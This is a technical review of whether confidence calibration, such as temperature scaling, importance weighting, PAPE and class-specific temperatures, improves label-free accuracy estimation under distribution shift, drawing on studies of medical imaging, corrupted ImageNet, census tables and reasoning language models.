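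The largest failure was on ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring system. Accuracy fell from 94.2% on the source to 58.6% on the target, calibration error rose from 0.26 points to 31.9, and the accuracy estimate was off by 31.6 points. Calibration error on the source was too low to suggest that the estimate would fail on the target.

Across the eight datasets, the correlation between calibration error and the error of the accuracy estimate was 0.96. It was still about 0.90 without the ASSISTments target data, so the result does not depend on that one failure. The correlation was 0.98 for precision and 0.87 for F1, but only 0.20 for recall. On ASSISTments, the model found over 99% of the positives, and the recall estimate was nearly right despite the very large calibration error.

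The hypertension dataset shows how errors can also cancel between measures. The share of people with high blood pressure rose from 40% in the source data to 58% in the target data, and calibration error rose to 14.8 points. The paper gives the sizes of the errors but not their directions. Only one combination of directions fits all four errors, so the estimates must have been roughly as follows.

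| Measure | True value on target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Precision | 75.3% | 63.9% |
| Recall | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| F1 | 58.6% | 58.7% |

The model's probabilities of illness were too low. Its positive predictions were right more often than these probabilities implied, and its negative predictions were wrong more often. These errors partly cancelled in the accuracy estimate and almost completely cancelled in the F1 estimate, so the F1 estimate was excellent even though the model was badly calibrated.

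### Neural networks on chest X-rays

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), an independent group, measured calibration error and estimation error for neural networks and got less encouraging results. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, they trained ResNet-50 networks to detect three conditions in chest X-rays. They used three public image collections and tested each network on its own collection and on the other two.

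AC with raw confidences had a mean error of 2.4 points on images from the network's own collection and 6.4 points on images from new collections. DoC-Feat nearly eliminated the error on the network's own collection, reducing it to 0.3 points, but did not help on the new ones, where the error was 6.8 points.

In preliminary tests by Flühmann and colleagues, temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error. One temperature may not have suited both kinds of prediction. Even on a network's own collection, the raw confidences gave precision estimates that were off by 47 points on average, although the accuracy estimates were close. Using a separate temperature for each class reduced the calibration error substantially. Neither correction systematically improved the estimates of accuracy and the six other measures, so the group left calibration out of the rest of the study.

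This is the best evidence against Kivimäki and colleagues' conclusion that AC "reduces the problem of estimation into a problem of calibration". Reducing calibration error lowers the upper limit on AC's error, but AC's error may already have been well below that limit. The evidence is thin because the paper shows these results only as bars averaged over all the networks, so it doesn't show how each network's estimate changed.

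Another of their experiments agrees better with Kivimäki and colleagues. For one network that detects fluid around the lungs, they varied the share of X-rays with the condition from 5% to 95%. Estimates based on average confidence were accurate only where calibration error was low.

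## How well calibration carries over to new data

Both sides of the dispute fitted the temperature on source data and applied it to target data, so it matters a lot whether the correction still works there. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues studied this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), two years before the dispute began. They trained classifiers in the usual way, then tested them on data they shifted further and further from the source.

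They classified photographs from CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet and photographs from ImageNet with a 50-layer one. They applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test photographs at five levels of severity, giving 80 shifted versions of each dataset. They also trained a network on Criteo, a dataset of 37 million records of whether someone clicked on an online advertisement. To shift this data, they replaced entries in the records with random values, and they replaced more entries to make the shift stronger.

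The comparison included temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which averages many predictions from one network with random parts switched off. The table shows the quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted versions, in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling.

| Data | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 → 2.2 | 12.7 → 4.9 | 28.8 → 18.0 |
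| ImageNet | 5.7 → 3.1 | 10.2 → 7.2 | 16.4 → 12.9 |
| Criteo | 4.1 → 5.5 | 9.7 → 11.3 | 13.5 → 14.9 |

Temperature-scaled networks were well calibrated on source data and under small shifts, but their calibration error rose steeply as the shift grew. Ensembles and dropout remained better calibrated. On ImageNet, their median expected calibration errors were 3.2 and 4.3 points, compared with 7.2 for temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on source data "does not usually translate to better calibration under dataset shift".

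### Worse than on the source, or worse than raw

A scaled model can be worse calibrated on the target than on the source and still be better calibrated on the target than the raw model, so this conclusion does not imply that calibration is useless or harmful under shift. The choice between raw and scaled confidence depends only on which is better on the target.

The *Supplementary Material for Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* reports the ECE of a ResNet-50 that identifies animals in wildlife-camera pictures, on source data and on a target with different camera angles, lighting and backgrounds. Raw ECE was 14.3 points on the source and 13.6 on the target. Scaled ECE was 2.7 on the source and 4.8 on the target. The shift nearly doubled the scaled network's calibration error and slightly reduced the raw network's, but on the target the scaled network's error was still about a third of the raw network's.

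Temperature scaling also beat raw confidence at all three quartiles on the corrupted photographs in the 2019 study. It removed more error where there was more to remove, but a smaller share of it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ECE by 3.5 points at the lower quartile and by 10.8 at the upper one, while the share of the error it removed fell from 61% to 38%. On ImageNet, the share fell from 46% to 21%.

Criteo is an exception, because temperature scaling made the ECE worse at every quartile. The median negative log-likelihood also rose, from 0.788 to 0.829. Ovadia and colleagues call this result striking but don't explain it or report the temperature. My best guess from the numbers is that the temperature was below 1.

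If the random entries made the network overconfident, a temperature above 1 should have helped. The network also saw each training record only once, so it had little chance to become overconfident in the way Guo and colleagues describe, by repeatedly fitting the same examples.

### One network at five levels of corruption

Zou followed a single network, a ResNet-152, through the five levels of ImageNet-C. The figures are ECE in percentage points, averaged over the corruptions.

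| Level | Raw | After temperature scaling | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 59% |
| 2 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 64% |
| 3 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 61% |
| 4 | 12.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 58% |
| 5 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 50% |

Calibration error after scaling tripled between the mildest and the strongest corruption. But scaling removed at least half of the raw error at every level, and it removed more points as the corruption got stronger.

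ECE is only indirect evidence of how well average confidence (AC) estimates accuracy, because it gives an upper limit on AC's error, not its exact size. At level 5, the scaled estimate of accuracy was off by at most 7.7 points for the average corruption and the raw estimate by at most 15.5, but either could have been much closer if errors in opposite directions cancelled.

### Sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A

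For three other targets, a second measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error, shows that hardly anything cancelled. With the predictions sorted by confidence, a running total adds the confidence minus 1 for each right prediction and the confidence itself for each wrong one. The KS error is the largest absolute value this total reaches, divided by the number of predictions in the dataset.

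After the last prediction, the running total equals average confidence minus accuracy, so AC's error can't exceed the KS error. If the network were overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, the total would rise and fall, and the KS error would normally be smaller than the ECE. When the KS error and ECE agree, the gaps between confidence and accuracy nearly all have the same sign, and AC's error is about the same size as both. The table gives the KS error and ECE for the ResNet-152, in percentage points.

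| Target data | Raw: ECE | Raw: KS error | Scaled: ECE | Scaled: KS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 24.63 | 24.63 | 15.79 | 15.79 |
| Renditions | 17.86 | 17.86 | 10.48 | 10.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.85 | 50.85 | 42.63 | 42.63 |

Temperature scaling improved the accuracy estimate by about 9 points on the sketches, 7 on the renditions and 8 on ImageNet-A. On the three versions of ImageNet-V2, scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.5 to 4.4 points, from 6.2 to 2.7 and from 4.3 to 1.7.

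Guillory and colleagues included ResNet-152 among their twelve architectures in 2021, and the sketches, the renditions and ImageNet-V2 make up five of their six natural targets. If all twelve networks had behaved like ResNet-152, scaled average confidence would have easily beaten raw average confidence in their results.

The two studies treated missing classes differently. For the renditions and ImageNet-A, Zou kept only the logits of the 200 classes in the target before applying the softmax, so the remaining probabilities added up to 1. Under this method, a temperature above 1 can only lower confidence. For the sketches, Zou used all 1,000 classes, whereas Guillory and colleagues counted 200. These results make it more likely that the handling of missing classes hid a benefit of calibration in 2021, although results from one network don't establish what happened with the other eleven.

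### Why a temperature from the source falls short

Zou attributes the remaining error to the difficulty of the data, defined as the number of wrong predictions for each right one. This ratio was 0.27 on the ImageNet photographs used to fit the temperature. Temperature scaling minimises the negative log-likelihood. A lower temperature reduces this loss on right predictions, while a higher one usually reduces it on confident mistakes, so a dataset with more mistakes than the source tends to need a higher temperature.

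Zou sorted photographs from the calibration set into new sets of varying difficulty, fitted a correction on each, and measured the expected calibration error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The corrections worked best when the new set was about as difficult as the original. All the photographs came from the same source, so a change in the model's error rate was enough to make the corrections less effective.

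The temperature is too low for hard data because confidence usually drops less than accuracy does. Difficulty alone can't explain the miscalibration, since a network whose confidence fell as much as its accuracy would stay calibrated however many mistakes it made.

More flexible corrections can fit the source data better but carry over less well to new data. Zou also tried splines, which fit a smooth curve from raw confidence to the observed rate of correct predictions. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the spline had an ECE of 0.9 points, against 2.0 for temperature scaling. Its ECE was also lower at level 1 of ImageNet-C, at 1.8 points against 2.5, but it was higher from level 2 onwards, and at level 5 it was 11.1 points against 7.7 for temperature scaling.

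On CIFAR-10 photographs with the strongest corruption, the spline raised a ResNet-20's mean ECE from 31.5 points to 33.8, while temperature scaling lowered it to 19.9. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the same corruption level, the spline did best, lowering ECE from 19.4 points to 11.5, compared with 16.0 for temperature scaling. So whether calibration carries over depends on the correction as well as the shift, and a good fit on the source data is a poor guide to which correction will do best.

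### Realistic shifts and pretrained networks

Roschewitz and colleagues used shifts that occur in practice rather than artificial corruptions, because a hospital is more likely to face a new scanner than digital noise. They tested mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides from other hospitals, eye photographs from other countries and wildlife pictures from other places, along with drawings and paintings of everyday objects.

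The corrections that worked best under shift were also fitted to a few images unrelated to the task. The experimenters added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten source images, and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. The fit then penalizes confidence on textures, which raises the temperature. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

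A higher temperature also lowers confidence on source data, where the reduction may be unnecessary. On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on source data, most clearly for the corrections that used textures. Average confidence would then probably give a closer estimate of accuracy after a shift, but one that is too low when the data hasn't changed.

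The raw confidences of some networks needed little correction under shift. On shifted data, the raw confidences of networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation did not differ significantly in ECE from those of networks calibrated with textures. The result of comparing raw with calibrated confidence can therefore depend on how much the training had already lowered confidence.

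Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. The resulting classifiers were better calibrated under shift than ones trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. Comparing networks of different sizes indicated that the advantage came from the pretraining rather than the size. Temperature scaling with textures still improved significantly on the raw confidences.

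For ensembles of three networks, scaling each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data, while scaling the average gave lower ECE on the source data of five tasks. Averaging lowers confidence, so an ensemble of calibrated networks tends to be underconfident on the source data, which helps offset the overconfidence that a shift adds. Textures often made the calibration of ensembles worse, perhaps because they further lowered confidence that averaging had already reduced.

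### Chest X-rays with temperatures below 1

The study by Zhang and colleagues includes cases where calibrating on the source data raised confidence. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from CheXpert to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They fitted a temperature for each network and condition on CheXpert, then tested the networks on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of X-rays from another hospital system. ECE and confidence are in percentage points.

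| Network and condition | Temperature | ECE on MIMIC-CXR | Confidence in wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 83.3 → 86.4 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 18.1 → 18.1 | 72.1 → 76.4 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 4.9 → 4.6 | 79.1 → 81.9 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 10.0 → 10.5 | 70.2 → 74.1 |

Zhang and colleagues warn that the higher confidence in wrong predictions could mislead clinicians. The warning is reasonable, but the increase was inevitable because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises the network's confidence in every prediction without changing which ones are wrong.

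The changes in ECE were small and well within the statistical uncertainty. They also don't show whether AC's accuracy estimate got better or worse. Average confidence rose in every setting. If the networks had been overconfident throughout, ECE would have risen by the same amount, but it stayed at 18.1 for the ResNet-50 on pleural effusion. The higher confidence must therefore have reduced the calibration error for some groups of predictions about as much as it increased the error for others.

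The temperatures are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues fitted them on only 202 X-rays. A larger calibration set might have given temperatures closer to 1, or even above 1.

### Language models

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. A common measure of its confidence in the whole answer is the geometric mean of these probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tests ways to correct this measure for nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

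The method can be used without knowing the right answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the experimenters record whether the two answers agree. They then use isotonic regression to replace each confidence with the rate of agreement among questions with similar confidence. One version starts from the token probabilities. Another learns a new score from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, and corrects that score in the same way.

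The table shows ECE measured against the correct answers, in percentage points. In the rows marked "transfer", the calibration questions came from a different dataset or group of languages.

| Questions | Raw token probabilities | Corrected token probabilities | Corrected hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same dataset | 10.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics, transfer | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
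| Mathematics, transfer between languages | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Question answering, same dataset | 29.3 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Question answering, transfer | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

The correction built on token probabilities and the one built on hidden states worked equally well on questions from the same mathematics dataset. When the experimenters moved them between two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and PolyMath, the token-probability correction became worse than no correction, while the hidden-state correction remained slightly better than none. In the other kinds of transfer, both still beat raw token probabilities, though in question answering their advantage was smaller than without a shift.

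Sampling 100 further answers to each target question and using the rate of agreement as the confidence gave an ECE of only 3.5 points for mathematics, so agreement between answers was not the weak point. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to the other.

More specifically, the correction may mostly have carried the models' accuracy on the calibration data over to the new questions. Token probabilities only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones, so a correction fitted to them will give many questions a confidence close to the average for the calibration data. On average, the models' accuracy differed by 12.5 points between GSM8K and PolyMath. A correction that assigned every question the accuracy on the calibration data would have been off by that much, which is not far from the measured ECE of 14.0.

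Other work on language models also reports mixed results. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling reduced models' overconfidence under shift, but the most confident predictions remained overconfident. This pattern also appeared with corrupted photographs. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that small auxiliary models trained to judge a language model's answers improved calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains did not consistently carry over to programming and factual questions.

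Whether a correction helps can also depend on the type of model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares confidence before and after Platt scaling on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Platt scaling is similar to temperature scaling but usually adds an offset. Mean ECE fell from 41 points to 26 for ordinary instruction-following models and rose from 30 to 33 for reasoning models. These figures don't isolate the effect of a shift in the data, but they are evidence that a correction that helps one kind of model may not help another.

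All of these language-model results are ECE figures, so they are indirect evidence about average confidence. Zollo and colleagues give more direct evidence from a test where the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. They compared average confidence with accuracy separately for answered and skipped questions. The corrected hidden-state score tracked accuracy much more closely than raw token probabilities did in both groups. But the calibration and test questions came from the same datasets, so there was no distribution shift.

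*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) makes a direct comparison under shift, though for older models. It uses average confidence, with and without temperature scaling, to estimate the accuracy of four models from the OPT and LLaMA families on multiple-choice tasks. Fu, Ye and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the possible answers to add up to 1. They chose the temperature by comparing average confidence with accuracy on labeled tasks, then applied it to tasks not used in the fit.

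This is a hard test because one temperature has to work for tasks that may have little in common. Fu and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict accuracy from the whole distribution of confidences. It beat every other method in 8 of 12 settings, some of which involved free-text answers, where average confidence did not apply. On average, its estimates were about as accurate as those obtained by labelling 40 examples from each new task. No method they tried, with or without temperature scaling, was reliable in every setting.

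## Calibration methods built for estimating accuracy on new data

A correction fitted on source data often works less well on the target. Several groups have therefore tried to calibrate for the target directly, without target labels. In place of labels, each method uses different information about the target.

### Reweighting the source labels

The X-ray model from earlier gives confidence 0.8 to every image but is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones. It is perfectly calibrated at hospital A, which produces equal numbers of each. At hospital B, 20% of the images are sharp and 80% are blurred, so accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. Average confidence (AC) is still 0.80, which is 6 points too high.

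No correction fitted only to confidences and labels from hospital A can remove this error. The model is already calibrated on hospital A's data, so temperature scaling would choose a temperature of 1 and isotonic regression would leave a confidence of 0.8 unchanged. Calibrated confidence would therefore give the same wrong accuracy estimate as raw confidence.

Hospital A's labels do contain the missing information, since they show how often the model is right on each kind of image. Importance weighting makes use of it by counting each source example according to how much more common such inputs are in the target:

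$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

Sharp images get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and blurred ones get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The sums for 1,000 labelled images from hospital A are as follows.

| Image | Number | Correct | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 500 | 450 | 0.4 | 200 | 180 |
| Blurred | 500 | 350 | 1.6 | 800 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | | 1,000 | 740 |

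After weighting, 74% of the predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct, so a calibrator fitted to the weighted data replaces 0.8 with 0.74. AC at hospital B becomes 74%, which matches the true accuracy. The corrected confidence is still 16 points too low for each sharp image and 4 points too high for each blurred one, but these errors cancel in the average.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, prove that the same trick works for any calibrator that minimises an average loss. Under covariate shift, the joint probability of an input and its label in the target is $w(x)$ times that in the source. It follows that

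$$E_{\text{target}}[\text{loss}] = E_{\text{source}}[\,w(x)\cdot\text{loss}\,]$$

The right-hand side requires labels only from the source. Minimising it over the temperature gives the temperature that best fits the target, provided the weights are correct.

Pampari and Ermon also simulated a case where ordinary calibration fails. They trained a small network on points in a plane, corrected it with isotonic regression on source data, and tested it on points with a different spread. Among target points with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, nearly 100% were positive. This correction could leave the model worse calibrated on the target than no correction, even though the probability of each label at a given point had not changed. Weighting with the true ratios calibrated the model nearly as well as target labels would have.

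In practice nobody knows the true ratios. The usual way to estimate them is to train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose it is trained on 1,000 images from each hospital. The weights needed are the odds that an image comes from hospital B. Of the 700 sharp images, 200 come from there, so the odds are 200 to 500, or 0.4. For blurred images they are 800 to 500, or 1.6.

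The method fails if the target contains kinds of inputs that the source lacks. Suppose hospital B's images are 20% sharp, 60% blurred and 20% from a portable scanner that hospital A doesn't own, and the model is right on only half of the portable scans, again with confidence 0.8. The weighted labels cover only the sharp and blurred images, on which the model is right 75% of the time, so the method estimates 75% accuracy when the true accuracy is 70%.

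Rare inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. If 10 of hospital A's 1,000 images were blurred, compared with 80% of hospital B's, each blurred image from A would get a weight of 80. Changing one of those ten labels would move the estimate by 8 points. Pampari and Ermon give a general bound on this noise, which grows as the two populations move apart.

### Weighted temperature scaling for neural networks

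In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), Park, Bastani and colleagues combined importance weights with temperature scaling and tested the result on small neural networks. Some of the networks classified digits, either handwritten (MNIST and USPS) or photographed on houses (SVHN). Others classified pictures of 31 kinds of office objects, taken from Amazon's website or photographed with a DSLR camera or a webcam.

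They report ECE and the part of it that comes from overconfident bins. The rest comes from underconfident bins, and subtracting it from the overconfident part gives the confidence gap. The table shows the resulting errors of AC in percentage points. AC was too high in every case.

| Source → target | Raw | Source temperature | Weighted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
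| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.0 | 25.4 |
| Amazon → webcam | 43.8 | 25.9 | 18.9 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 26.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |

Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the error in the accuracy estimate on five of the seven shifts and roughly doubled it on the other two. Those two are examples of what Guillory and colleagues reportedly found in 2021, that raw confidence can give a better accuracy estimate than scaled confidence. In one, the network trained on DSLR pictures was right on 30% of the Amazon pictures, but AC estimated its accuracy at 65% before scaling and 96% after.

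Since scaling raised average confidence, the fitted temperatures must have been below 1. The validation sets, with only 74 DSLR pictures and 119 webcam pictures, were probably too small to contain many mistakes, a problem Mattei and Loureiro warned of. This is a good reason to distrust a temperature fitted to a handful of mistakes. It is hardly a reason to leave models uncalibrated, because the raw estimates were still useless on these two shifts.

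Importance weighting could do almost nothing about it. If nearly all the source predictions are correct, nearly all the weighted ones are too, whatever the weights. Of the other five shifts, weighting helped a great deal on one, helped modestly on two and did harm on two.

The harm probably came from unstable weights. For MNIST → SVHN, the weighted method's ECE had a standard deviation of 9 points over ten runs on the same data. Few handwritten digits look like house numbers, so most got a weight near zero and the temperature depended on the few with larger weights.

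Park and colleagues tried to avoid extreme weights by training extra layers in which source and target images look alike, and computing confidences from those layers. For DSLR → Amazon, this reduced ECE from 66 points to 21. Overconfidence accounted for only 4 of the 21 points and underconfidence for the other 17, so AC would have been about 13 points too low on average.

### Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation

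Białek and colleagues designed their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), for monitoring classifiers with two classes on tables of data. It applies importance weighting separately to each new batch:

1. Collect labelled source records and a batch of unlabelled target records.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the two apart. For each source record, it gives a probability $h$ that the record came from the target.
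3. Give each source record the weight $\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target records.
4. Using these weights, fit a calibrator on the source records that turns the model's score into the probability of the positive class.
5. Apply the calibrator to the target batch, take the corrected probability of whichever class the model predicted, and average.

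The calibrator is used only to estimate accuracy and doesn't change the model's predictions. It therefore doesn't have to preserve the order of the scores, and Białek and colleagues used LightGBM, a general regression method, instead of temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

Researchers tested PAPE on US census records from all 50 states, using five prediction tasks, including income and employment. They trained five kinds of model on records from 2015, used 2016 as the labelled source data, and estimated accuracy in batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and failed models, 959 combinations of model and dataset remained, with 36,557 batches.

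The errors in the table are mean absolute errors divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across random samples of 2,000 source records. For a model with 80% accuracy, that standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points. The last column covers eight TableShift datasets.

| Estimate | Census | TableShift |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | 1.62 | 2.11 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), raw scores | 1.58 | 1.94 |
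| Difference of Confidences with a fitted line, raw scores | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| AC after source calibration | 1.08 | 1.79 |
| Weighted source accuracy | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.52 |

PAPE had the lowest error in both tests, but the margin is small. A drop from 1.08 to 0.97 is about 0.1 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. This is partly because there was little room for improvement. Białek and colleagues calculate that chance variation alone gives an error of about 0.8 when accuracy is stable. PAPE's advantage was greater when accuracy had changed a lot. Its root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 1.28 compared with 1.75 for source calibration.

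Białek and colleagues mention the "conflicting reports" of 2021 and 2022 about whether calibration is useful, and they present PAPE as a remedy for calibration that deteriorates under shift. Their comparison doesn't settle the conflict because it omits average confidence (AC) computed from raw scores. The two methods that do use raw scores process them in other ways, so we can't infer from their errors how well AC would have performed without calibration.

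The TableShift result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Białek and colleagues fitted all the estimators on labelled data from both the original and the shifted populations, because some of the shifted sets were very small. The fitting therefore used labels from the kind of data the estimators were tested on.

PAPE only slightly outperformed the weighted source accuracy, as we should expect. In the X-ray example the two estimates are identical, because the calibrator's only output is the weighted source accuracy, 74%. With many confidence levels they can differ, because PAPE also uses the confidences the model gives to the target inputs. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's estimate varies less from sample to sample when there is no shift, but the proof treats the calibrator as known and so ignores the noise in fitting it.

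They state that PAPE will not work under concept shift, or where target records fall outside the range of the source data. It also needs enough labelled data to train both the discriminator and the calibrator, and it needs more as the number of input features grows. They recommend it mainly for data with few features, which excludes most of the image classifiers in the original dispute. Three of the four researchers work for the monitoring company NannyML, although the comparison here is only between calibration methods.

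An alternative is to make the model distinguish between the different kinds of input. If the X-ray classifier gave sharp images a confidence of 0.9 and blurred ones 0.7, AC would estimate accuracy correctly for every mixture of the two, without weights. Multicalibration generalises this by requiring calibration to hold within many overlapping groups of inputs. Białek and colleagues prove that if the groups are rich enough to express the weights for a given covariate shift, calibration error on the target is no larger than the bound that held on the source. They didn't adopt this approach because it usually involves changing the model and the groups would have to cover every shift that might occur.

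### Choosing the temperature from an estimated accuracy

Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC) is meant for networks that developers have already adapted to the target using unlabelled target images. A separate method first estimates the adapted network's accuracy on the target, and UTDC uses that estimate to set the temperature. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) introduced UTDC, and the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* also describes it.

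This is reasonable if the aim is to obtain better confidences for individual predictions. It is circular if the aim is to estimate accuracy. In the simplest form of the idea, the temperature is the one at which average confidence equals the estimate:

$$\text{AC}(T) = \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{target}}$$

AC then equals the separate method's estimate, including any error in it. For example, suppose the X-ray model has two classes and a confidence of 0.8 for every image. If the separate method correctly estimates accuracy at 74%, a temperature of 1.33 brings AC to 74%, but if it wrongly estimates 85%, AC becomes 85% with a temperature of 0.80. One could not tell from the confidences which estimate was wrong. If the separate method were AC after source calibration, the procedure would return the source temperature.

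Bahi's method for graph networks sets the temperature from an accuracy estimate in the same way and has the same limitation. Every method that calibrates for the target shares it to some extent, because a model that is perfectly calibrated on the target has an AC equal to its accuracy there. Anyone who could find the right correction would therefore already know the accuracy. Importance weighting avoids this circularity only because it uses outside information, namely the source labels and the assumption that they still apply to similar inputs.

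The 2024 experiments included UTDC*, a version of UTDC given the true target accuracy. Comparing the two shows how much of UTDC's calibration error comes from the accuracy estimate, and any error left in UTDC* must have another cause. Neither result can show that average confidence after UTDC estimates accuracy better than the separate accuracy-estimation method did on its own.

### A temperature for each class

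Li and colleagues, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate using only source data. They fit a separate temperature for each predicted class to try to make the correction more robust. For class $j$, they choose $T_j$ so that the model's average confidence on the validation examples it assigns to that class equals its accuracy on them.

This method was designed for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single temperature can then get the overall average right only if the errors for different classes cancel out.

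Suppose a skin classifier labels 900 of 1,000 source images benign, with confidence 0.95, and is right on 90% of them. It labels the other 100 malignant, with confidence 0.60, and is right on 80%. Its average confidence (AC) is 91.5% and its accuracy is 89%. A temperature of 1.18 lowers the two confidences to 0.92 and 0.585, which makes AC equal to accuracy.

Now suppose a specialist clinic has more serious cases, so the model labels half of the clinic's images malignant, but within each label it is right as often as it was on the source. Accuracy at the clinic is 85%, while AC is 77.5% before scaling and 75.4% after. Temperature scaling makes the estimate worse, even though the model was overconfident on the source and the fitted temperature was above 1. Using a separate temperature for each label, 1.34 and 0.29, would correct both confidences and give an estimate of 85%.

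In the experiments, the separate temperatures made much less difference. The table shows mean errors of AC in percentage points.

| Source data | Target data | Raw | One temperature | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes | corruptions | 32.6 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes | corruptions | 46.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | other institutions | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

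The single temperature removed between 47% and 87% of the raw error. Using separate temperatures changed the result by less than a point and made it slightly worse on two of the three tasks. Both versions match average confidence to validation accuracy instead of minimising the negative log-likelihood, so these results don't compare the two ways of fitting.

Li and colleagues report that separate temperatures reduced the mean error from 7.33 points to 7.06, averaged over ordinary confidence and three other scores that summarise the logits or probabilities. But for ordinary confidence alone, the error rose from about 6.5 points to 6.6, using their equal weighting of the 197 test settings.

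The corruptions probably left the method little to correct, because they damage the images without changing how common each class is. If errors for common and rare classes cancel out on the source data, they may also cancel out on the target data. When Li and colleagues tested on only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, class-specific versions of the estimators reduced the error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful.

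Class-specific fitting helped far more with other measures. Li and colleagues estimated how much a model's outlines of parts of the heart overlapped with an expert's in scans from four new sites. The error was 15.9 points with raw confidence, 13.8 with one temperature and 3.4 with class-specific temperatures. Most of each scan is background, which is easy to classify, so a temperature fitted to overall accuracy mostly reflects the background. Li and colleagues fitted the class-specific temperatures to the overlap itself.

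Li and colleagues call the transfer of calibration from validation data to the target data "an assumption, not a guarantee". They expect it to hold best when only the scanner or imaging protocol changes, and advise against relying on it when the patients differ or experts label the images differently.

### Why no calibrator is safe for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that target accuracy cannot be identified without some such assumption. Their Proposition 1 holds even for someone who knows the exact source distribution, including labels, and exactly how common each input is in the target.

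If two different sets of label probabilities are both possible, they disagree about some class on some group of inputs. A classifier that predicts that class for those inputs then has a different accuracy under each set, and unlabelled data cannot show which is true. More data would not help, because the proposition already assumes unlimited data.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift. In a label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Their example has two classes whose inputs follow two bell curves, and the target inputs are a mixture of the same curves in new proportions. Covariate shift and label shift can both explain this target perfectly, but they imply different error rates. (Garg and colleagues say the rates differ for every classifier. There is an exception when the source classes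 are equally common and the classifier's threshold is exactly halfway between the curves, but the argument needs only one classifier for which they differ.)

A version with X-rays shows what this means for calibration. Half of the source patients are ill. A shadow appears in 90% of the ill patients' images and 30% of the healthy patients' images, and the model predicts illness only when the shadow is present. It is right on 75% of the source images with a shadow and 87.5% of those without, or 80% overall. Its raw confidences for these two groups are too high, at 0.87 and 0.96 respectively, and a temperature of 1.7 corrects both exactly.

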